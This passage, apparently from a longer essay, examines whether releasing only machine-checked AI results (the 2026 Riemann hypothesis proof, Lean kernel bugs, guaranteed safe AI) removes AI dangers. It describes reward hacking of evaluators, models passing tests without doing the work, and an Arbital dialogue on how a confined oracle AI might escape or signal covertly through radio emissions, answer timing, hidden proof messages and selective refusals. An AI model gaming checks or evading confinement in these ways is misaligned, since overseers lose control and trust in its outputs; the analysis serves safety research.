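Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes that in theory, once the statement is correct, all that matters about the proof is that it exists. Readers therefore had to understand a definition a few lines long, and machines could do the rest. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if every checking program had an unnoticed bug that this particular proof triggers.

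Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude to run the checks. But the result does not depend on Claude's judgement, because Lean's kernel and nanoda are older programs by other people, and Sutherland's export is public, so anyone with about 100 GB of memory can repeat the check. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a similar check from the original source. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the compilation, the axiom check and two kernels all finished without errors.

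On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival proof produced by the traditional method, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Torres notes, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Expert readers can miss errors for a long time in an argument of that length, and Alpöge's proof would have been more than 250 times longer if written out.

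The certificate leaves mathematicians without an explanation. Rubinstein's guide to the argument runs to 265 pages, and the second version still reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it. The new proof is much easier to study, and because its code is so different, it is some further evidence that the original did not depend on an obscure bug.

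### Bugs in the kernel

Such confidence would have been harder to justify four months earlier. A flaw in a proof kernel is serious because someone who can get a single contradiction past the kernel can use it to "prove" any statement.

On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers released a fix for a flaw of this kind, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that the flaw did not affect the recommended way of checking proofs from untrusted sources, but the next flaw did. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, according to which any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof. A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug of its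 own.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, gives the details. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. Nanoda's bug was already known, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. A researcher at OpenAI then used a specialised security AI system to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel and found several, all of which nanoda caught. So using a second kernel works if both are up to date. Still, the Collatz proof depended on two flaws at once, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if nobody had been looking for them. Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

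In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), a computer scientist who works on Lean, explains that these bugs came to light in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. People had found very few in the many years before. People then began to worry that an agent told to prove something hard might look for a bug instead. Breitner considers this worry theoretical so far, because he has never seen an agent try it without being asked to.

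Breitner's answer was a checker that comes with its own proof. On 30 July he began by asking Claude for a program that would justify each of its steps in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. After a few weeks the program worked on a good part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical. For its successor, con-leche, Claude worked under Breitner's close supervision to write a single proof covering everything the checker could ever accept. The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker and also addresses the concern that Lean's logic might be inconsistent.

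We still have to take some things on trust. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so there is some circularity. And the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could have bugs. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Compiler bugs would now have to affect both programs to let the same false proof through.

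The concern about compilers and supporting software is realistic. In April 2026 a researcher had Claude attack lean-zip, a file-compression program that other AI agents had proved correct in Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that more than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code but did find one in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program depends on.

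Library size is also becoming a problem. The Lean community is discussing libraries of more than a billion lines, and de Moura writes that the current way of running external checkers cannot handle them.

### How search magnifies a weak check

Most verifiers are much less strict than a proof kernel, and search makes a loose check worse than it looks. Suppose that right candidates have frequency p and always pass, and that each wrong candidate passes with probability e. Out of N candidates, Np are right and pass, while N(1 − p)e are wrong and pass. The share of accepted candidates that are right is therefore:

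p / (p + (1 − p)e)

If p is one in a million, a billion candidates give these results:

| Chance that a wrong candidate passes (e) | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Share of accepted that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | about 1 | about 99.9% |

If a check passes one wrong answer in 10,000, then 99.99% of the answers it accepts from a human expert who is right half the time will be right. When the same check is applied to a search that almost always fails, 99% of the accepted answers are wrong. N cancels out of the formula, so searching for longer gives more accepted answers but not more reliable ones. The check is only useful if e is well below p, so rarer solutions need a stricter check.

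A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two such checks that each pass one wrong candidate in 10,000 would together pass one in 100 million, which raises the share of right answers from 1% to 99%. The Collatz disproof shows why this independence should not be assumed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming exercises. They had models write at least 200 solutions to most of the tasks in one benchmark, kept those that passed its standard tests, and ran them on a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones, so many of these models could not match a single attempt by a strong model however many tries they had. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts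 was often below ten, even with free computing, and with a high enough penalty it was best not to try at all. The models are old, but the limit comes from the arithmetic and applies to any generator with a low p and an imperfect check.

The formula treats e as fixed, but e can rise during an evolutionary search. If one candidate exploits a loophole that earns a very high score, its descendants inherit the loophole, and most of the stored candidates may soon use it. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score from an evaluator without doing what its designers wanted.

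In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write fast programs for graphics chips. The company claimed that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Outsiders could not reproduce the gains, and one of them worked out why. Sakana admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that its program-writing system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator and so sometimes avoided the correctness test. The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared this to a student marking their own homework. The generated programs had run in the same environment as the code that tested them, whereas the Riemann checkers read a file of data that was not executed.

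Other evaluators for the same kind of program have failed in similar ways. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways that models passed its tests without doing the work. Some generated programs did nothing and passed because the evaluator read the answer from reused memory. Others contained the required custom code but never ran it, and called a simpler routine instead.

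One way to catch this is to add a second evaluator that the search doesn't use. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, applies this method to thousands of runs by three frontier models. The agents improve their code against one set of tasks, and the researchers then judge it on another set that the agents never see. If the first score rises and the second does not, the agent has learned to satisfy the first evaluator. The scores on the hidden tasks can't be used to choose which candidates survive, because the search can then learn to exploit those tasks too.

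### When the specification is wrong

Sakana's checker was faulty, but a checker can also work perfectly and apply the wrong specification (the precise statement of what counts as an acceptable answer). *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a post about tests for code-optimising agents, notes that tests "verify outcomes, not intent." The KernelBench programs that called an existing routine gave correct results, and the evaluator correctly reported this. Its designers wanted new code, but they had only specified correct output.

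Mathematics has the same problem in a milder form. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. It compiles and looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and no proof of it could pass the kernel. But a system that had to prove or disprove the statement could return a one-line disproof, which the kernel would correctly accept.

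An expert would notice a mistake in a short formal statement at once, but longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, and the definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. That is reasonable evidence, but it gives weaker assurance than mathematicians had for the Riemann hypothesis, where the definition was short and already in Mathlib.

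Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. By the count on Xena, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code always covers the main result, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with checked code could easily assume it does.

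A written proof can be wrong even when the Lean proof that accompanies it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The bad proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so its Lean proof was valid but did not check the original argument. The paper also reports mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. In one lemma, OpenAI's written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five.

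They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes its theorem. The mismatch makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who builds on the paper's version of the lemma, which Lean never checked. They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and Buzzard finds that an expert can usually tell quite easily whether a statement is right.

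Software specifications are often much less complete than mathematical ones. One of the main theorems about lean-zip is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. The part of lean-zip that unpacks archives had no theorems, and the attack revealed a way to crash it.

### Goals that nobody has specified

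Many goals have no automatic verifier. For example, nobody has written a procedure that determines whether a hypothesis is new, important and worth a year of work. Ding and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the difference between what AI research systems produce and what anyone can check. Their August 2026 survey examined 24 working systems in detail. The developers of 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs that others would need to reproduce a run, and only 38% described any method for checking that an idea was new.

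Developers could fix part of this now by publishing more, but other problems are harder to fix. Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, using their own results to decide what to do next. Only one of these, which predated language-model agents, had a check inside the loop that outsiders had validated. Many of the others rely on a model to judge their results. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. The survey's clearest successes, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, work on problems for which somebody could write an automatic verifier.

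Interactive proofs might extend what people can check. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks questions that only an honest prover can reliably answer. For example, a colour-blind person can use one to test whether two balls differ in colour. The person hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who sees no difference has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Each round halves e, so the verifier can make it as small as the search requires.

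Computer scientists have similar protocols that let a verifier check a long computation with far less work than running it. These protocols fail when the computation relies on something outside itself, such as human judgement or the web. *How to Avoid Debate*, an ICML 2026 paper, proves that a single AI model can still convince a weaker verifier if the outside answers have a particular algebraic structure, or if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of those answers are wrong. An earlier approach, debate, needs two evenly matched models, at least one of them honest.

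A conclusion that averages thousands of human ratings could be robust in this sense, unlike a diagnosis that depends on a single laboratory result. Even in the favourable settings, a passed check shows only that the model carried out a stated computation correctly, so somebody still has to decide which computation would identify an important hypothesis.

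## Which dangers a checked output removes, and which remain

A passed check is evidence that an answer is right. Premise 2 is the much stronger claim that the main dangers of AI go away if people release only checked answers. Advocates of narrow systems worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that nobody gave it and people cannot stop it.

### The provability oracle

Writers on AI safety often call a question-answering system an oracle. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, point out that the word can mean either a module that people consult about one domain, as AlphaProof's users do, or a superintelligent system that only answers questions. The superintelligent kind is harder to make safe, because if its goals were bad it might look for a way around any restriction.

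In Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because she thinks it is obviously safer than one that acts. Bob replies that such an AI will only be as safe as its goals. If the builders make a mistake, the system may come to pursue a different goal, and "only answering questions" is difficult to define formally.

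Bob also argues that the safety a restriction adds has to be weighed against the usefulness it takes away. A "genie", an AI that acts in the world, might be able to protect people from other dangerous AIs. An oracle could hardly do that except by explaining how to build a genie, in which case its builders might as well have skipped the oracle. If an oracle were only 0.01% safer than a genie, Bob would not consider the added safety worth the lost usefulness.

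Alice then adds restrictions. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the currents in its circuits also produce radio waves, which a very intelligent system might learn to use. Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice offers to tell it nothing about people, but Bob thinks it could work out a great deal from its own code. Alice cuts the answer down to a few bits. Bob says the AI could still send information by choosing when to answer, so Alice controls the timing too.

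Alice suggests using a few bits of output from an AI to choose the better of two policies for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that nobody could trust the answer, because an AI with bad goals might pick the policy that leads to a hostile AI later, and might even coordinate with that future system.

In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The AI writes a proof, and a verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier. The AI can't choose the question or explain its answer, and it can't get a false theorem accepted.

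Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He accepts that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead if they had had this machine all along. His own field, the mathematics of AI safety, would be ahead by perhaps a month, because most of the work is thinking up the right theorems. Researchers very rarely know exactly which theorem they want but not whether it is provable.

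Alice therefore proposes to let the AI suggest theorems, such as the outline of an AI design together with a proof about it. This worries Bob again, because the proof could be valid while the design contained a trap that the theorem didn't cover, and an AI that chooses what to prove has many ways to influence how people build the next AI. Arbital's lesson is that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should say concretely how they would use it, because the uses people think of often turn out to be unsafe or not very useful.

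### How much choice an answer leaves

A system that outputs k bits can choose among 2^k messages. One bit allows two messages, while a 3,000-character page at eight bits per character allows 2^24,000. Longer outputs tend to be more useful, because an explanation or an engineering design takes many bits to write down, but they also give a hostile system more room to mislead readers or hide something.

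A verifier improves this trade-off considerably, because the system can then only give an answer that the verifier accepts or give none. If there are M acceptable answers, the system has M + 1 options. Its range of choices therefore depends on M rather than on the length of the answer. For example, RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on public numbers of about 617 digits, each the product of two secret primes. If somebody asks an AI for the smaller prime, the answer is around 1,000 bits long, but only one answer is correct, so the AI can only give it or withhold it.

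A theorem has infinitely many valid proofs, so a 17-million-line proof could contain a hidden message even if every step is correct. This is why the verifier in the dialogue doesn't show the proof to human readers.

Interactive proofs suggest a way to get long answers without giving the AI much choice. One proposal confines a powerful AI so that it can exchange messages only with a simple verifier, and releases only the verifier's conclusion. With ordinary written proofs, the verifier can confirm that a solution exists if it is given one it can check quickly, but confirming that no solution exists is often much harder. A verifier that can ask random questions can in principle confirm both kinds of answer for any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that took.

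People can therefore extract a whole design through yes-or-no questions. They first ask how long the shortest acceptable design is, then whether any acceptable design of that length starts with 0. If the verifier confirms that one does, they set the first digit to 0, and if it confirms that none does, they set it to 1. They then repeat the question for each later digit, keeping the digits already set. A design of 10,000 bits takes about 10,000 questions. The questions pick out a single design, the first in numerical order among the shortest, so the AI can't substitute one with a trap in it.

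The AI can still refuse to answer. With 1,000 questions there are up to 2^1,000 patterns of answers and refusals, so many narrow outputs can together carry as much information as a wide one. A commenter on Arbital argues that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. For instance, it could answer only the questions that lead researchers towards a design it preferred. People could reduce this risk by fixing the questions in advance and putting them to different AIs. But with a fixed list they can't follow up on what they learn, which makes the system less useful.

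It is also unclear how much extra work these protocols would require from the AI. Someone must also write a specification, and if it omits an important property, the first acceptable design may be a bad one even though the AI did not influence it. Current discovery systems don't work this way. AlphaEvolve returns whole programs, and Alpöge released every line of his proof.

### What proving the Riemann hypothesis changed

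The dialogue's example is no longer hypothetical, since Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Claude is a general model that worked with a mathematician for months, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits it with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because they used nothing like Alice's machine, the proof is not evidence that anyone can confine a superintelligent system, but it helps test Bob's objection that the answer would be useless.

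So far the practical effects support Bob's view. In Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg writes that the proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography. To make an RSA key, a computer tries random numbers until it finds primes. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, already gives the expected number of tries. Near a number x, about one number in ln x is prime. For a prime of 1,024 bits, ln x is about 710, so a computer that tries only odd numbers needs about 355 attempts on average. The tighter bound that follows from the Riemann hypothesis does not noticeably change this number, and it doesn't help anyone factor a key.

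Mathematicians gained more. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, an anonymous fact-checking page, hundreds of theorems no longer need the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis". Dropping those words only requires knowing that the hypothesis is true, so one reliable bit from Alice's machine would have been enough. Mathematicians need the proof itself to learn why the hypothesis is true, or to find methods that work on other problems. The mathematician Kit Yates thinks much of the proof's importance lies in what it shows about AI. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Yates expects people to look back on it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

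But Bob sets a very high standard. He asks whether a machine could save the world from hostile AI, and dismisses ordinary progress as adding "one more thingy" to a big pool. Most useful research is of this kind, and few people would turn down decades of progress in mathematics because it didn't save the world. Someone who wants better algorithms, materials and medicines can therefore reject Bob's standard and still accept most of his reasoning.

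This reply has two limits. Bob wanted to use AI to stop other people from building dangerous agents, and verifier-gated discovery can produce many valuable small gains without helping to do that. Most of those gains also require more than a one-bit answer. Google needed the formula for assigning jobs to machines, and a proof that a better formula existed would have been of little use. Anyone who wants these gains must therefore accept outputs that carry more information than those Bob was prepared to call safe.

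### Correct results that can still do harm

The outputs of these systems differ greatly in what they can do after release. A Lean proof mostly gives people information. It might help somebody attack an encryption system or train a better AI, but it doesn't act by itself. The one small exception is malicious code hidden in the Lean source, which checkers can avoid running by reading the proof as plain data.

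A program that passes its checks can still do harm when it runs, perhaps on millions of machines. If a program takes a 64-bit number as input and behaves badly on exactly one value, a million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding that value. A formal proof that the program always gives the right output might not rule out that it also copies private data to another computer. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what the program can access. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula, for example, can only rank machines that other software has already approved.

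The usual way to test a program is to run it, so a dangerous candidate can do damage before the verifier rejects it. Sakana's faulty evaluator let candidate programs interfere with their own tests. The generator can also do damage before its output is checked. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so a perfect check on their final answers would not have prevented the attack. Premise 2 therefore needs secure confinement as well as a verifier. A network that can only suggest proof steps is much easier to confine than a general model that can write and run any code.

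A molecule has to be made before it can hurt anyone, which gives people another chance to stop it. But the check usually covers very little. A score for how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, for example, gives little information about its other effects in the body. Under the guaranteed safe AI approach, researchers would try to write specifications for such effects, but most biological effects have nothing close to a reliable automatic check.

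### Misuse of narrow tools

Some results are dangerous because they meet the specification. To prepare for a talk on the misuse of AI in drug discovery at a September 2021 arms-control conference, scientists at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used software for finding medicines to search for toxic molecules instead. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that within hours the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. One was a known nerve agent, and some of the new ones appeared to be even more toxic. Nobody made any of them. The scientists wrote that in decades of using computers to improve human health, they had never considered that their work could be misused.

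The software was narrow and was not an agent pursuing its own goals. It found high-scoring candidates, as designed, so a rule allowing only high-scoring candidates to leave the system would not have stopped these. The scientists called for controlled access to such models, better ethics training and a hotline for reporting misuse.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, considers the alarm unreasonable and remarks that the world already has enough chemical weapons. The molecules' toxicity was also a prediction that no laboratory had tested. These are good reasons to doubt that the experiment added much danger by itself. They don't affect its main result, which is that the same tool could serve opposite purposes with very little extra work.

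Biological design tools raise the same concern, and the harm could spread much further. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that designs proteins to treat influenza could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. They cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse, but they stress that most of these models pose no substantial risk. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 state-of-the-art tools that rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and another 15 "Amber" (needing individual assessment). The share of tools with these ratings is probably lower among biological models in general, since the assessment covered only leading ones.

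General models have stronger safeguards against misuse than narrow ones. Yassif, Teran and Palmer, in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, note that the leading language-model companies test for dangerous abilities, study how people might misuse their models and restrict some uses. Users of openly available protein design tools rarely face such barriers. A policy that moved money from general models to narrow ones could therefore fund a field with weaker safeguards, unless it also paid for new safeguards.

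Nobody knows how to build a reliable verifier for harmlessness. In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that content checks are poorly suited to biology because scientists can't yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. They would add checks on users, with research institutions vouching for their own scientists. Yassif and colleagues propose screening the request instead of the result. A new protein may not resemble anything in a database, but the protein it is meant to bind to is often well known, so software can flag requests that involve sensitive targets. Their prototype covers one type of tool, and they say it needs more work.

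Developers can also remove dangerous data before they train a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) finds that this works for protein models, weakening the targeted ability without doing much damage to others. But the protection may not survive further training. Many biological models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them, and the developer can't take them back. Closed models avoid this problem, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) observes that when companies keep their latest models private, outsiders know less about what the models can do.

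Narrow models are easier to review for danger before they are trained. Hanke and colleagues point out that developers usually know what a specialised biological model is for before they build it, whereas general models can develop dangerous abilities that nobody intended. A funder could therefore require a review of risks and benefits before training if the developers could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous ability, or if they planned to train it on sensitive data about pathogens. Most projects would meet neither condition and could go ahead without delay. This approach would work less well for broad biological models, whose abilities are harder to predict, and no binding rule currently requires such reviews.

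General agents make narrow tools more dangerous. Many of the most advanced biological tools are hard to use without training in both biology and computing. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, warns that agents could help untrained people use these tools and help experts design more serious threats. It adds that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, since agents may bypass or disable them. This partly supports the proposal, because lack of expertise would remain a barrier to misuse if narrow tools existed without general agents. If both exist, however, agents can use each new narrow tool as well.

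Harvard's Belfer Center also lists physical barriers that still stand between a design and an attack, including laboratories, trained people, equipment and suppliers, but judges that they are weakening. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND recommends nine measures that reinforce each other, including limits on access to dangerous information and materials, and ways to detect misuse. Steph Guerra, the lead author, said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra also favours giving legitimate scientists special access to the most sensitive data, because closing it off completely would slow research. All these measures apply to the people who use a tool or its results, so they would be necessary even if every verifier worked perfectly.

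### Faster training of general models

Narrow discovery can also speed up the development of the general systems it is supposed to replace. AlphaEvolve has already cut Gemini's training time by 1%. One saving of this size hardly matters, but ten independent ones would compound to a cut of almost 10%, and 69 would halve the training time. A developer could use the saved time to train a larger model.

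AI development is unusually well suited to this kind of search. Developers can quickly measure how long a computation takes or how well a small model predicts text, so they already have many of the evaluators they need. Bob's remark about AI safety research suggests that safety will benefit less, because its hardest questions are often about what to specify. If that is right, discovery systems with automatic verifiers could make general agents much more powerful sooner while doing relatively little to make them safe. They may still help with some safety work, such as finding and fixing flaws in software that confines AI systems.

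Companies that train general models can use a new verifier for mathematics or programming to reward a model for answers that pass. A public programme to build better verifiers could therefore strengthen general models even if everyone it funded worked only on narrow systems. Funders could limit this effect by choosing fields with few direct uses in AI training, such as catalysts or power grids, and by keeping some results private. Neither measure would help much with general-purpose mathematics and software, where the same result may be useful to almost everyone.

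### What training on a faulty check does to the searcher

If a verifier has a loophole, training a generator on the verifier's decisions rewards the generator for exploiting that loophole. Besides producing bad answers, this training might change how the generator behaves on other tasks.

There is evidence that lessons from one narrow domain can spread in this way. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies language models that begin to misbehave broadly after further training on insecure code, including in areas unrelated to programming. The paper proposes that the extra training erodes the internal structures that a model's safe behaviour depends on. These models learned from examples instead of discovering loopholes by trial and error, as models do in reward hacking, so this is only indirect evidence about training on a faulty verifier. It is still a good reason to be careful when the generator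 is a general model.

The risk is much greater for a general model because it can also write to people, give advice and use software, and changes to its internal structures might affect all of these. A small network that only suggests proof steps could also learn to exploit a bug in a proof checker and produce false proofs. That would be a serious problem for mathematics, but the network would have no way to deceive people in conversation or misuse tools.

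The danger also depends on whether the model learns from the search. Gemini does not change while AlphaEvolve is searching, so if a program exploits a loophole, the exploit stays in the database of programs. If developers later train Gemini on those programs, the model may learn to exploit loopholes itself. Checking the discovery system's output would not remove that risk, because the company might also use the model as a chatbot or an agent, where no verifier checks what it does. Developers who want to use a general model for discovery could keep it fixed during the search, or train a separate copy that they use only for discovery.

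### Dangers removed, reduced and unchanged

Each entry in the middle column is the effect of the output check alone, without any other safeguard.

| Danger | Effect of releasing only checked results | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| A false proof convinces people | Removed, if the formal statement is right and the kernel is sound | Independent kernels and expert review of the statement |
| A wrong design or program looks right | Reduced | How strict the verifier is and how complete the specification is |
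| A system manipulates people through its choice of answers | Reduced, almost to nothing if only one answer is acceptable | Who picks the questions, and what happens when the system doesn't answer |
| An accepted program has harmful side effects | Reduced if the specification covers them, otherwise unchanged | Limits on what the program can touch |
| The generator acts on the world during the search | Unchanged | Secure confinement, which is easier for a narrow generator |
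| Somebody uses a correct result to cause harm | Unchanged | Access controls, screening and physical barriers |
| Discoveries speed up the training of general models | Unchanged | Which problems people fund and which results they publish |
| A faulty verifier teaches the generator bad behaviour that spreads | Unchanged for a general model, very small for a special-purpose one | Whether developers train the generator on the verifier's decisions, and where else they use it |
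| Other developers build dangerous general agents | Unchanged | Competition, law and investment |

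## Guaranteed safe AI: from checking results to checking effects

An AI system that plans when to charge a hospital's battery might find the schedule with the lowest possible electricity bill. A discovery verifier can confirm the arithmetic, but the hospital also needs to know whether the schedule could leave it without power. Researchers in guaranteed safe AI want verifiers that can check what an output will do in the world.

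*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the approach. The 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

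If the approach works, it would make premise 2 much stronger, because a verifier could then reject a correct answer because of its likely effects. It would also weaken the case for avoiding general agents, since the same kind of guarantee could cover an agent.

### World model, specification and verifier

A world model takes the current situation and a proposed action and returns what could happen next, either as probabilities or as a set of possibilities. It must include every effect that matters for safety, but it can leave out other effects. Where its builders are unsure, they should include too many possibilities rather than too few.

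The safety specification takes a possible course of events as input and outputs whether it is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide through collective deliberation how much risk a specification allows. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no higher score to pursue.

The verifier takes the AI system, the world model and the specification. It returns a limit on the probability of a violation, with evidence that other people can check. The guarantee has this form:

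P_M(π violates S) ≤ ε

Here π is the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, and S is the specification. P_M is a probability according to the world model M, and ε is the largest risk the verifier could not rule out. The policy can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how developers produced the policy.

### A guarantee for a battery

Suppose the hospital's battery holds 100 kWh, and an AI controller buys and sells electricity to save money. Each hour the controller chooses an amount c to add, anywhere from −20 kWh (selling) to +15 kWh (buying). The hospital uses an amount d, so if the battery starts the hour with x, it ends with x + c − d.

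That equation and the charger's limits come from the equipment's data sheet, and they form most of the world model. The rest is the claim that, in any given hour, the chance of the hospital using more than 10 kWh is at most 1 in 100,000. Engineers would estimate this from meter records. The specification comes from the hospital's managers and its regulator, who require the battery to hold at least 20 kWh throughout the next 24 hours.

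Assume that the battery starts with at least 20 kWh and that power flows steadily within each hour. If the hospital uses no more than 10 kWh in an hour, the charge stays at 20 kWh or above as long as x + c ≥ 30. The controller can always meet this condition, because even at 20 kWh it only has to buy 10. The verifier therefore has to confirm this inequality for every situation the controller might face. If it holds, the charge can fall below 20 kWh only if the hospital uses more than 10 kWh in some hour, so the risk over a day is at most 24 × 1/100,000, or 0.024%.

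The inequality could be difficult to confirm for a large neural network, because the network may also respond to prices and weather forecasts. A simpler method is to put a small program between the network and the battery. Whenever the network proposes an action with x + c below 30, the program buys 10 kWh instead. The proof then covers the program and holds for any network behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend backup controllers of this general kind, along with monitors that watch for signs that the world model is wrong.

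The guarantee weakens over longer periods. Over a year (8,760 hours), the same calculation allows a risk of nearly 9%. One remedy is to approve the controller for a short period and verify it again with fresh data before renewing the approval.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes the charger works. If the charger breaks when the battery is at 20 kWh, the charge will drop below the limit within the hour, even though the proof is still valid. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy with a perfect proof will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. With δ at 1 in 10,000 per hour, this lower bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year.

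### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade different versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so a 5 on one is not equivalent to a 5 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
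| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
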